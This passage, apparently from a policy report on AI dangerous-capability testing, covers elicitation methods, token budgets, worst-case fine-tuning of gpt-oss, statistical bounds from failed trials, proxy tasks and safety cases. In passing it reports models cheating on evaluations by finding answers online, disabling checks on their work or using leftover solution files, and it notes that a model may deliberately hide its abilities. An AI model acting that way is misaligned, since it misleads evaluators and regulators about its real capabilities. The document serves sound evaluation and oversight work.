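For example, Toolformer is a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on some tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain from tools was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20 times. Most of the methods in the review had gains above 5 times. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, although some methods made the model a hundred times as expensive to run.

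Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. They relied on published papers, which mostly describe methods that worked. Each gain also applied only to certain tasks. For example, a calculator doesn't help a model with biology. AISI still cited gains of 5 to 20 times in its 2025 elicitation protocol, but some of the methods are now out of date. Current models, for instance, reason step by step without being asked, so a tester can't get that improvement again.

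### Setting up the trial

The testers first choose an ability and an actor to imitate. For the test networks, the ability might be breaking into a medium-sized company without human help, and the actor might be a criminal group with several months to work. These choices determine which methods the testers may use, including whether they should fine-tune the model.

Next they measure a baseline, using plain instructions and a simple scaffold, so they can tell how much their later work adds. AISI's checklist also asks for a small pilot study and an early decision about how to analyse the results. AISI's researchers report both the methods that helped and those that didn't, which saves other teams from repeating the failures.

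Testers must improve the setup on different tasks from those used for the final score. Otherwise they may find tricks that work only on the tasks they practised on. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, recommends three separate sets of tasks in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Testers use two to five tasks to see how the model behaves, 70–80% of the tasks to tune the setup, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. The guidance covers automatically graded tests that are simpler than a network attack, but it notes that many of the same practices apply to agents.

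This split makes the final score less precise. With 100 test networks, the testers might have only 22 left for the final test. If the model broke into 10 of them, its score would be 45%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 27% to 65%. A regulator with a danger threshold of 30% would want more networks, because that interval includes 30%. The split percentages are only a rule of thumb, and a team with thousands of tasks could hold back a larger share.

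The testers then switch to a helpful-only version, if they can get one. How much this raises the score depends on the subject. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's gpt-oss model always refused one set of questions about biological threats but never refused the hacking challenges it was given. Removing refusals could therefore raise its biology score a great deal without changing its hacking score.

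### Instructions, tools and scaffolds

Many early failures have trivial causes. The model may misread the task, miss part of its instructions because of a software bug, or submit its first answer without checking it. METR (2024) calls these "spurious" failures and recommends correcting all of them, even if they first appear in the final test. Testers can fix the problem and run the task again, or count the attempt as a success. If the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical point, METR advises testers to try to improve its reasoning on the practice tasks, but to accept the failure if it recurs in the final test. METR described these guidelines as informed guesses, because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

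Some improvements help with one task and hurt another. A model that checks every step may make fewer mistakes on a short task but run out of tokens on a long one. AISI warns that elicitation methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, so testers can't assume that the instructions that worked best on last year's model will work best on a new one.

For a network attack, the scaffold should at least let the model type commands, see what happens and keep track of its progress. Developers sell much more elaborate scaffolds. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares two of them, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.5) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5), with METR's general-purpose scaffolds. Neither tool made a statistically significant difference to the time horizon. When METR repeatedly resampled the results to estimate the effect of chance, Claude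 Code outperformed METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples and Codex did so in 14.5%.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports similarly small differences in success. With the same model, the scaffolds' success rates were within 8 percentage points of each other, but the number of tokens used per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40. An inefficient scaffold could therefore do much worse in a trial with a tight token budget.

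Other comparisons have found much larger effects. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, rising to 99% with new software connecting the model to the test. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, switching to Claude Code nearly doubled Opus 4.5's accuracy.

A scaffold probably matters most when it removes an obstacle. Two good general-purpose scaffolds let a model do much the same things, so replacing one with the other adds little. But if a scaffold loses information that the model needs, the model may fail tasks it could otherwise solve. Testers should try at least two quite different scaffolds and find out why one did worse.

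### More computing and more attempts

Test-time compute is easy to increase, and in hacking it has a large effect. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and Irregular, describes tests with much larger token budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and its software condensed earlier work so that models could continue past the limit on how much text they can read at once. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when given more than 10 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size required twice as many tokens as the last.

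AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, using an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%. For the best models, the time horizon on hacking tasks was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million tokens. The longest task in this set takes a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation.

A low token limit lowers performance most on long tasks. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. A low limit could therefore hide a model's ability to carry out a long attack while hardly affecting its score on short exercises.

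Some tasks benefit much less from extra tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. The table covers the five benchmarks outside hacking, on which they tested six models. TerminalBench has tasks that a model performs by typing commands, SWE-Bench Pro has real programming problems, Humanity's Last Exam has expert questions from many fields, and HealthBench has medical conversations.

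| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (percentage points) | Still rising at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | Yes, for all six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | For some models |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly for newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | For one or two models |
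| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | No |

When the usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from its upper end. This explains why TerminalBench's gain looks so small compared with the 25 percent improvement that AISI found on software tasks between one million and ten million tokens. Most of that improvement probably came before 7.3 million tokens. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

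AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing an attack. METR's software tests are a partial exception, since giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

Feedback from the tester can also affect scores substantially. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit one answer after another. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised scores by 25 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was right, but by only 9 points when they weren't. A trial should therefore provide such feedback only if the actor it imitates would get it.

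The main scores in that study also count an attempt as successful if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks. As with pass@k, the higher score matters only to users who can recognise a right answer.

Testers also have to decide whether to spend their tokens on one long attempt or several short ones. Splitting the budget among ten attempts, and counting a question as solved if any of them succeeded, raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did better with one long attempt, so testers who want the maximum should try both.

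One of AISI's hardest tests is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million. A newer version of the same model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one in 3 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer version's average progress had levelled off close to the end of the attack by 100 million tokens. The two versions had the same name but quite different results, so a trial report should identify the exact version.

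The scores developers publish at launch can understate progress if read on their own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra, without its usual safeguards, succeeded on 42.4% of tasks in ExploitGym, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on 30.3%. Astra also used substantially fewer output tokens, so the gap might have been wider if both had used the same number. Neither score shows what the model could do with ten times as many tokens.

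### Fine-tuning for the worst case

Fine-tuning takes more preparation than the earlier steps. The testers need access to the parameters and a good set of training examples, and they must keep the final tasks out of that set. Fine-tuning matters most when a developer plans to publish a model's parameters, because anyone with enough skill and computing power can then train the model further.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company studied how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. They assumed the attacker could collect specialist data and spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, then tried to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking.

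They compared the results with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "high" danger level. They also tested DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, whose parameters were already public. If gpt-oss did no better than these models after the extra training, releasing it would probably give attackers little they didn't already have.

In biology, the training raised the model's score from 0% to above the human experts' 20% on questions that the released model always refused. The trained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by one point. On four tests from SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

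Fine-tuning hardly changed the hacking results. The fine-tuned model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the difference could have been due to chance. It failed every simulated network attack unless it received hints. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, which training on hacking challenges did little to fix.

Wallace and colleagues also tried several other ways to improve the hacking results, but none added more than four percentage points. More attempts would have helped, but they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach a 75% success rate. That many attempts might be practical for someone looking for flaws in public code, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

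According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach the "high" level for biological and chemical risks or for hacking. The company then released the original model and kept the fine-tuned versions private.

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is a good example of a maximum-performance trial because OpenAI described the attacker, used its own best training methods and reported what didn't work. The comparison was also cautious. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival public models, so the study may have overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already do. The absolute scores may still have been too low, because the training data were limited and the scaffolds were simple. The result applies to a model from 2025 and is weak evidence about the much stronger ones that followed.

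A failed attempt at fine-tuning is also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* gives some ordinary reasons why training might not work. For example, the testers might have too few examples, or the model might do best with a strategy that no human would use, in which case teaching it to copy human solutions could hold it back.

### Reading the transcripts

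A transcript is the record of everything a model wrote and did during an attempt. Testers should read transcripts from the pilot study onwards, because they can't tell from a score alone why a model failed. In METR's comparison of scaffolds, for instance, the scoring software rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. METR found the problem by reading transcripts of attempts in which Claude Code or Codex had done unexpectedly badly, and corrected the scores.

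A model can also score lower because of the company running it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a provider may let the model read less text at once or run it with less precise arithmetic, and either can weaken its performance. Testers can often detect this by comparing their first results with the developer's published scores.

Transcripts can also show that a score is too high. Some models have found the answers online, disabled the checks on their work or used solution files left behind by mistake. METR has another model search the transcripts for cheating, and a person then reviews the cases it flags. OpenAI blocked web pages containing solutions when it tested gpt-oss.

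Correcting these errors requires judgment, which gives a developer a way to influence the result. METR's 2024 guidelines therefore treat a much lower score after excluding or repeating attempts as a warning sign. They also suggest that an outsider read the final transcripts and check the explanation for each failure. This review can catch bugs and careless testing, but it may not reveal that a model is deliberately hiding its ability.

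### When to stop

Testers can always try one more way to improve a model's performance, so they should choose a stopping rule before they see the results. METR's rule depends on why the model is failing. Testers first fix every trivial problem, then work on the main remaining causes. If new causes keep appearing, they may stop after addressing the five most important.

For test-time compute, the testers can look at how fast the score is still rising. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half that budget:

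slope = [score at full budget − score at half budget] / log₁₀(2)

The slope is the number of percentage points gained for each tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose the model breaks into 42% of networks with 25 million tokens and 45% with 50 million. The slope is then 3 / log₁₀(2), or about 10 points, so the testers should continue if the actor they are imitating could afford more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues treat a slope below 1 as nearly flat. They used this threshold to describe their results, but a regulator could also use it as a stopping rule.

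A flat curve doesn't always mean the model has reached its limit. The scaffold might restrict the number of steps, or the model might keep submitting the same wrong answer. Scores can also level off at very different heights. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest models in the study both stopped improving, probably because the oldest was stuck and the newest had nearly finished.

Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose that with a small token budget, 100 attempts cost €400 and 10 succeed, or €40 per success. With a larger budget, 100 attempts cost €900 and 30 succeed, or €30 per success. With the largest, they cost €1,500 and 33 succeed, or about €45 per success. A criminal group looking for the cheapest way into many companies would choose the middle budget. A state that badly wanted to enter one particular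 network might pay for the largest, so testers imitating a state shouldn't stop at the budget with the lowest cost per success.

### Trials with people

The tests described so far measure what a model can do largely by itself once experts have set it up. An *uplift trial* measures how much the model helps other people, as in the tests with novices mentioned earlier. The organisers randomly choose who can use the model. If 30% of the people with the model succeed, compared with 20% of those without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points.

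Uplift trials matter most when a person has to do part of the work. The Frontier Model Forum notes that if a trial covers a whole sequence of steps, evaluators don't have to guess which skill is holding people back. A model that writes excellent laboratory instructions may still be of little use to a beginner who can't carry them out.

AISI reports that models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions about biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in the lab. Yet in a 2025 trial by the research group Active Site, in which 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory, those with access to language models did no better overall than those with just the internet. The main tasks were completed by 5.2% of the group with models and 6.6% of the group without. The models were older than today's, but the trial shows that a model's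 written answers can be a poor guide to what novices achieve with its help.

The two kinds of test have different maximums because the result depends partly on the user. A novice may ask the wrong question or miss a mistake, which lowers the result below the model's own best performance. A skilled user might raise it above that level by spotting errors and steering the model away from them. To find the maximum for novices, the organisers should teach them to use the model well and give them enough time to practise.

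Uplift trials also need many participants when success is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 5% to 10%, a trial would need more than 400 people in each group. A trial with about 75 per group could easily miss that increase. Testing the model alone is usually faster and more relevant if the regulator is worried about automated hacking, but a regulator worried about novices making weapons also needs evidence about people.

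### What a minimum protocol could require

Regulators could turn these steps into a minimum protocol for developers' trials. It might require the developer to:

- specify the ability, actor, permitted methods and budget before the trial starts
- test a helpful-only version and identify it exactly
- try at least two different scaffolds, including the best published one for that kind of task
- keep the final tasks separate from those used for tuning
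- report scores at several token budgets, and continue until the curve is nearly flat or the actor's budget runs out
- fine-tune the model if the actor could do so
- explain every failure in the final test and keep the transcripts for inspection

The first requirement would stop a developer from changing the rules after seeing a worrying score. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering such plans in advance and reporting the results. Two of the co-authors work at the European Commission's AI Office, so at least some of the people who enforce the EU's rules already know the idea.

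METR also recommends that testers sign a declaration that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team would then try to find one. A regulator could arrange this for a random sample of trials, which would give developers a reason to search hard for improvements themselves without requiring a second team every time.

One objection to a fixed protocol is that it would soon be out of date. AISI used to estimate hacking time horizons with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and has since found that raising the limit to 50 million makes the best models' horizon about seven times as long. If a law had adopted the lower limit, developers could have complied with it while missing much of what their models could do. A list of required prompts or scaffolds would also go out of date, and developers would then have to spend time on methods that no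 longer help.

The law could avoid some of this by specifying the procedure and letting the regulator update the numbers, perhaps every six months. Between updates, developers would have to exceed the minimum budget if the score was still rising and the relevant actor had the resources to go further. The EU Code's requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation adapts to new methods, but a developer may not know how much work satisfies it. A numerical minimum would make that clearer, though meeting it shouldn't excuse a developer from using a better available method.

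Regulators would still have to choose those numbers with limited evidence. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when extra compute stops letting a model solve harder tasks. It is also looking for ways to predict results at large budgets from tests at smaller ones. Until those methods are ready, any minimum budget in a protocol should be provisional.

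## What can a trial prove about what a system cannot do?

A trial can prove that a system has an ability, but not that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a test network once, and the testers confirm that it didn't cheat, it can break in at least sometimes. If it fails a hundred times, the testers have learned only that their methods failed within their budget. Another team might succeed with a better scaffold, or the same team might succeed on its next attempt.

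A system can fail a test it is capable of passing for two reasons. The testers may never have tried an approach that works, which is an error of method, or they may have had a working approach and been unlucky, which is an error of chance. A setup that succeeds 2% of the time has about a 36% chance of failing fifty times in a row. More attempts reduce only the error of chance. Meta could have repeated its 2024 hacking tests thousands of times without discovering what Google's researchers found by giving the models a debugger.

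Medical researchers have the same problem when a study finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the study looked for harm, how many patients it followed, and for how long. Statistics can help only with the number of patients.

### How much a run of failures rules out

Suppose that a model succeeds with probability p in each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. A high value of p would make a long run of failures very unlikely, so testers can rule out high values. The usual cut-off is the value at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

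(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require them to use it when a trial finds no cases of a particular side effect.

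The table shows what the bound means if an attacker can make 1,000 attempts.

| Failed attempts in the trial | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Nearly 100% |
| 100 | 3% | Nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 58,400 | 0.005% | 5% |

If testers try 100 times and fail every time, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. To keep the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts below 5%, the rate has to be under about 0.005%, and testers need about 58,000 failures without a success to show that. In general, they need about 58 failures for every attempt the attacker can make. If a regulator accepted a 20% chance of success, testers would need only about 13 failures per attempt.

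At €15 per attempt, 58,000 attempts cost nearly €900,000, which a large developer could afford. At €1,000 per attempt, which is plausible for a long attack with a large token budget, they would cost €58 million.

The 95% describes the procedure, not the particular model. If testers used the procedure on many models whose true success rates were above the bound, they would wrongly clear at most 5% of them.

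### What breaks the formula

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, that attempts don't affect each other, and that the scoring is right. If the scoring software misses half of all successes, for example, the bound doubles to about 6/n.

The bound also covers only the kind of task the testers used. Even 58,000 attempts at one network provide very little evidence about another. Testing many networks once each is better, but if the model fails on each of 100 networks, there might still be 3% of similar networks that it would break into every time. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, knowing the exact success rates on the tested tasks would still leave uncertainty about the untested ones. The bound extends to other networks only if the testers chose theirs at random from the same population, and nobody has a list of all the networks that a criminal might attack.

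Attempts can also fail for a shared reason. If a bug stops the model from using its command line, a hundred failures provide hardly more information than one. An attacker may also learn from each failure and do better next time, whereas the formula assumes a constant success rate.

In an attack with several steps, the bound depends heavily on what the attacker keeps after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, using an earlier test of two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models. The testers had divided a task into four milestones and run each model ten times from a prepared state at the start of each milestone. Each model failed all forty of its runs.

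Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts someone could make before the chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. They counted each try at a single milestone as one attempt. If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, the forty failures support a limit of 169 attempts, or 185 with a more elaborate computer-assisted proof. If the model keeps every milestone it has passed, the limit is only 10.

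The difference arises because a model that loses all its progress when it fails needs four successes in a row. If each milestone has a small success rate p, its chance of finishing within B attempts is roughly B × p^4. A model that keeps its progress needs four successes, consecutive or not, so its chance is roughly (B × p)^4 / 24, which grows much faster with B. A hacker who steals a password and then fails at the next step usually still has the password, so the lower figure is often the relevant one for hacking.

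Even these figures assume that the model does no better from a position it reached itself than from one the testers prepared, and the test can't check this assumption. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues warn that the main danger of their method is that people will quote its results as unconditional claims of safety.

### Proxy tasks

Testers can rarely make tens of thousands of attempts at a dangerous task, and some tasks are too dangerous to attempt at all. They often use a *proxy task* instead, an easier task that a model would have to master before it could do the dangerous one. If a model can't find a planted flaw in a small program, it presumably can't find an unknown flaw in a power station's control software.

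*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could build such an argument for hacking. The developer first picks an actor, a type of attack and a target, such as a technically trained person with no hacking experience who looks for flaws in critical infrastructure. It should start with the easiest dangerous scenarios, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. As proxies for these scenarios, it uses hacking exercises in which the player has to find a hidden piece of text. It measures how well people at different skill levels do without the model and sets a threshold at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. If beginners using the model still score below that threshold, the developer concludes that the model doesn't give beginners an apprentice's hacking ability.

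The weak point is the claim that a model would have to master the proxy. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested a version of this claim in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), using ten multi-step tasks and mostly GPT-4o. They ran each whole task 100 times, then ran each milestone 100 times and multiplied the milestone success rates together. When they counted a run as successful only if the model passed every milestone in order, the two methods agreed on nine of the ten tasks. When they counted any run that reached the right final answer, the true success rate fell outside the milestone estimate's margin of error on seven tasks. The milestone estimates were consistently too low because the model had found routes that skipped a step assumed to be necessary.

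Højmark and colleagues chose tasks with a strict order, so the problem is probably worse for real attacks. The Frontier Model Forum adds that two models might together pass a proxy that each fails alone, for example if one is good at ideas and the other at carrying them out. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that a developer in a hurry to release its model has a reason to choose proxies the model is bad at.

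A proxy task supports a claim that a model can't do something only while the model fails the task. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Nobody can now cite an inability to find known flaws as evidence that the model is harmless, though the result doesn't prove that it can carry out a major attack.

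### Safety margins

A safety margin can cover some of the methods that testers missed. Goemans and colleagues recommend setting the danger threshold conservatively, partly because some attackers have resources that testers lack. A state might have a secret database of software flaws, for example, and fine-tune a stolen model on it.

Nobody has a reliable way to decide how large the margin should be. The earlier cases suggest that it would sometimes have to be very large. Poetiq's scaffold added 23 percentage points to Gemini 3 Pro's score, and better tools raised the top score on Meta's buffer-overflow tests from almost zero to the maximum. A ten-point margin would have been too small in both cases, and one large enough for the Meta case would have made every possible score count as dangerous.

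A margin measured in resources may be more useful than one measured in percentage points. If the relevant attacker could spend €100,000, the testers could spend €1 million and see whether the model still fails. This guards against an attacker who works somewhat harder than expected, but not against one who invents a better method.

### Extrapolating from smaller budgets and models

Testers can also run a model at several small budgets, fit a curve to the scores and extend it to the attacker's budget. AISI's hacking tests suit this approach because scores rose steadily with each doubling of the token budget.

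Developers can extrapolate to larger numbers of attempts in the same way. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses between 1 and 100 attempts per problem to predict the success rate over up to 1,000, then checks the prediction against a separate set of 10,000 attempts per problem. A regulator could ask for the same kind of check, at least on harmless tasks, before accepting a developer's extrapolation.

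The method is weakest when a model scores zero at every budget tested, which is also when a developer most wants to use it. The curve is flat, so extending it predicts zero at larger budgets too. The model might be unable to do the task at any budget, or it might begin to succeed just beyond the largest one tested.

Developers can also extrapolate between models, treating a new model as safe because it resembles an older one that caused no trouble. The Frontier Model Forum considers this reasonable when both models are far below the danger level, but less reliable close to it. Højmark and colleagues point out that small reductions in the error rate can dramatically improve performance on tasks with many steps. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds in about 1% of attempts, so a trial of 50 attempts would more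 likely than not produce no successes. A successor that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in about 36% of attempts.

### Forecasting rare successes

A trial with no successes still gives information about how close the model came to succeeding. Testers can use the scores a language model gives to possible next word-pieces to calculate the probability that it would produce a particular dangerous answer, even if it never does so during the trial.

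Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to estimate the risk from far more questions than they tested. They generated a large number of questions asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, they calculated the model's probability p of giving a specified harmful answer, and converted it into a score:

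ψ = −log(−log p)

Among the riskiest questions, the logarithm of the share of questions scoring above a threshold falls roughly in a straight line as the threshold rises. Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it to predict how risky the worst question in a much larger set would be.

Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 questions to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across a wider range of tests, forecasts of the risk from the single worst question were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. An underestimate gives a developer false confidence, and these forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

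These are good results for predictions so far beyond the data, but a factor of ten is a lot if a regulator has to choose between 1% and 10%. The forecasts also depend on just ten questions, and they assume that attackers draw their questions from the same source as the testers and don't adapt when the model refuses. The method would be hard to apply to a 20-hour attack on a network, because there may be millions of successful sequences of actions and the testers can't specify one in advance.

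Another method relies on an expert to find rare successes. At each step, the model suggests several actions, and the expert picks the first useful one. The tester then multiplies the estimated success rate by 1 / (i × (i + 1)), where i is the position of that suggestion in the list, so even picking the first suggestion halves the estimate. A model that completed ten steps with the expert always picking its first suggestion would have had no real help, yet its estimated success rate would be 1 in 1,024. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were always too low and had little relation to the true rates.

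### "Declare and Justify"

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that developers should state and defend the assumptions behind their tests. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that is very worried about advanced AI. They identify three main assumptions in tests of existing models: that the testers have thought of every important route to harm, that a model that fails the proxy tasks would also fail the dangerous ones, and that the testers have adequately elicited the model's abilities.

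Some researchers think a developer might be able to defend its elicitation as adequate if the worry is misuse by people. Testers can fine-tune a helpful-only version of the model, which is trained not to refuse requests, while the public gets only a monitored service. The testers should therefore be able to get more out of the model than an attacker could. This advantage disappears if somebody steals the model or the developer publishes its parameters.

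The assumption is much harder to defend if the worry is that an AI system will cause harm on its own. Testers then have no human attacker whose skill they can match, so they have to get close to the model's true limit. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to show that testers have done this. An AI system might also use methods that no human would think of, and these might not require the skills that the proxy tasks measure.

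Predictions about future models need further assumptions. Developers hope to notice warning signs, such as modest hacking skill, before a model becomes dangerous. That works only if the signs appear well before the danger, but nobody can predict how much more training compute separates the two, and both might first appear in the same model.

Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish their assumptions and justifications and that outside experts review them. Regulators could halt development if the tests showed unacceptable danger or if the justifications were inadequate.

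The disclosure requirement is useful and would add little work. The developer in the earlier example, which made one attempt per network with a basic scaffold, would have had to explain why a criminal group would do no better. Halting development is a much bigger step. Barnett and Thiergart themselves think that many of the assumptions can't currently be justified, so a regulator that applied the rule strictly might have to stop most frontier development immediately. People who think the danger is that great will consider this an advantage. Others could reply that a developer shouldn't have to prove its model is incapable of harm if it can show that its safeguards would prevent the harm.

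### Safety cases that rest on inability

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the idea in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). An *inability argument* is a safety case, or part of one, that relies on the system being too weak to cause serious harm even without safeguards.

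*Safety Cases* (2024) breaks the standard inability argument for AI into six claims. The testers have identified ways to cause harm, and have designed proxy tasks that a model must be able to do to cause harm in any of those ways. The model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning, and fine-tuning reliably brings out the abilities they test. The model will stay incapable while it is in use. Finally, the testers are about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the users and the AI system would be.

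The argument fails if any one of its six claims is false. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each claim and the doubts are independent, the reviewer should be only about 74% confident (0.95^6) in the whole argument. Goemans and colleagues suggest calculating confidence this way because their template has only two options for each claim, true or false.

In 2024 most developers argued that their systems were safe because the systems lacked dangerous abilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that this argument would stop working as models crossed danger thresholds, and that developers would then have to argue that nobody could use those abilities to cause unacceptable harm.

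That has now happened for hacking. An early sign came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company wasn't certain the model was dangerous, but "we can't rule it out" (TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*). Anthropic had reversed the burden of proof by adding safeguards when it couldn't show that the model lacked a dangerous capability, instead of waiting for proof of danger.

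Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Anthropic had publicly said Fable 5 could cause serious damage without safeguards. Its November successor, Fable 5.2, has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers to approved users with fewer restrictions. The case for letting the public use Fable therefore depends on its restrictions.

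OpenAI also relies on safeguards for its strongest models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection. During training, the company relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it can't yet fully trust the model to behave well.

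Developers still argue that their systems lack more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, for example, maintains that Mythos 5.2 is below its second threshold for biological risk and one of its thresholds for autonomy. In the biology tests, expert teams used the model to write research plans, and no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the biology decision but complains that Anthropic hasn't specified what score would have changed it. This is a serious gap because a developer with no fixed cutoff can always decide that the latest score is low enough.

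Mowshowitz rejects the autonomy decision. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate was for a different internal model, though Mowshowitz considers the two models reasonably close in capability. A trial cannot easily settle the dispute because the threshold concerns the effect on a whole company's research rather than success on a task.

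### The wording of a certificate

An honest certificate shouldn't contain the phrase "the model cannot". It should separate what the testers observed from what follows statistically and from what they merely believe, so that a regulator knows which parts to challenge. For the invented network test, it could read:

> Between 2 and 27 November 2026, we tested version 4.1 of this model, without its refusal training, on 300 company networks chosen at random from our collection of 5,000. We used separate practice networks to choose the best of five scaffolds and to fine-tune the model. The model made one attempt at each of the 300 networks, with a limit of 50 million tokens, and did not break into any of them. If the attempts were independent and our scoring was correct, we are 95% confident that this setup would succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts on networks from this collection. The chance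 of any success in five attempts would then be below 5%, but someone who makes 1,000 attempts could still be almost certain to succeed. We believe that a criminal group with €1 million and six months would not do much better per attempt, assuming that it has no better scaffold or training data than we had and that our networks resemble its targets. We have not tested these assumptions, and our reasons for making them are attached. We have not shown that the model is unable to break into company networks, and someone with a different method or a larger budget may succeed.

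## Could the developer or the system hold back during a trial?

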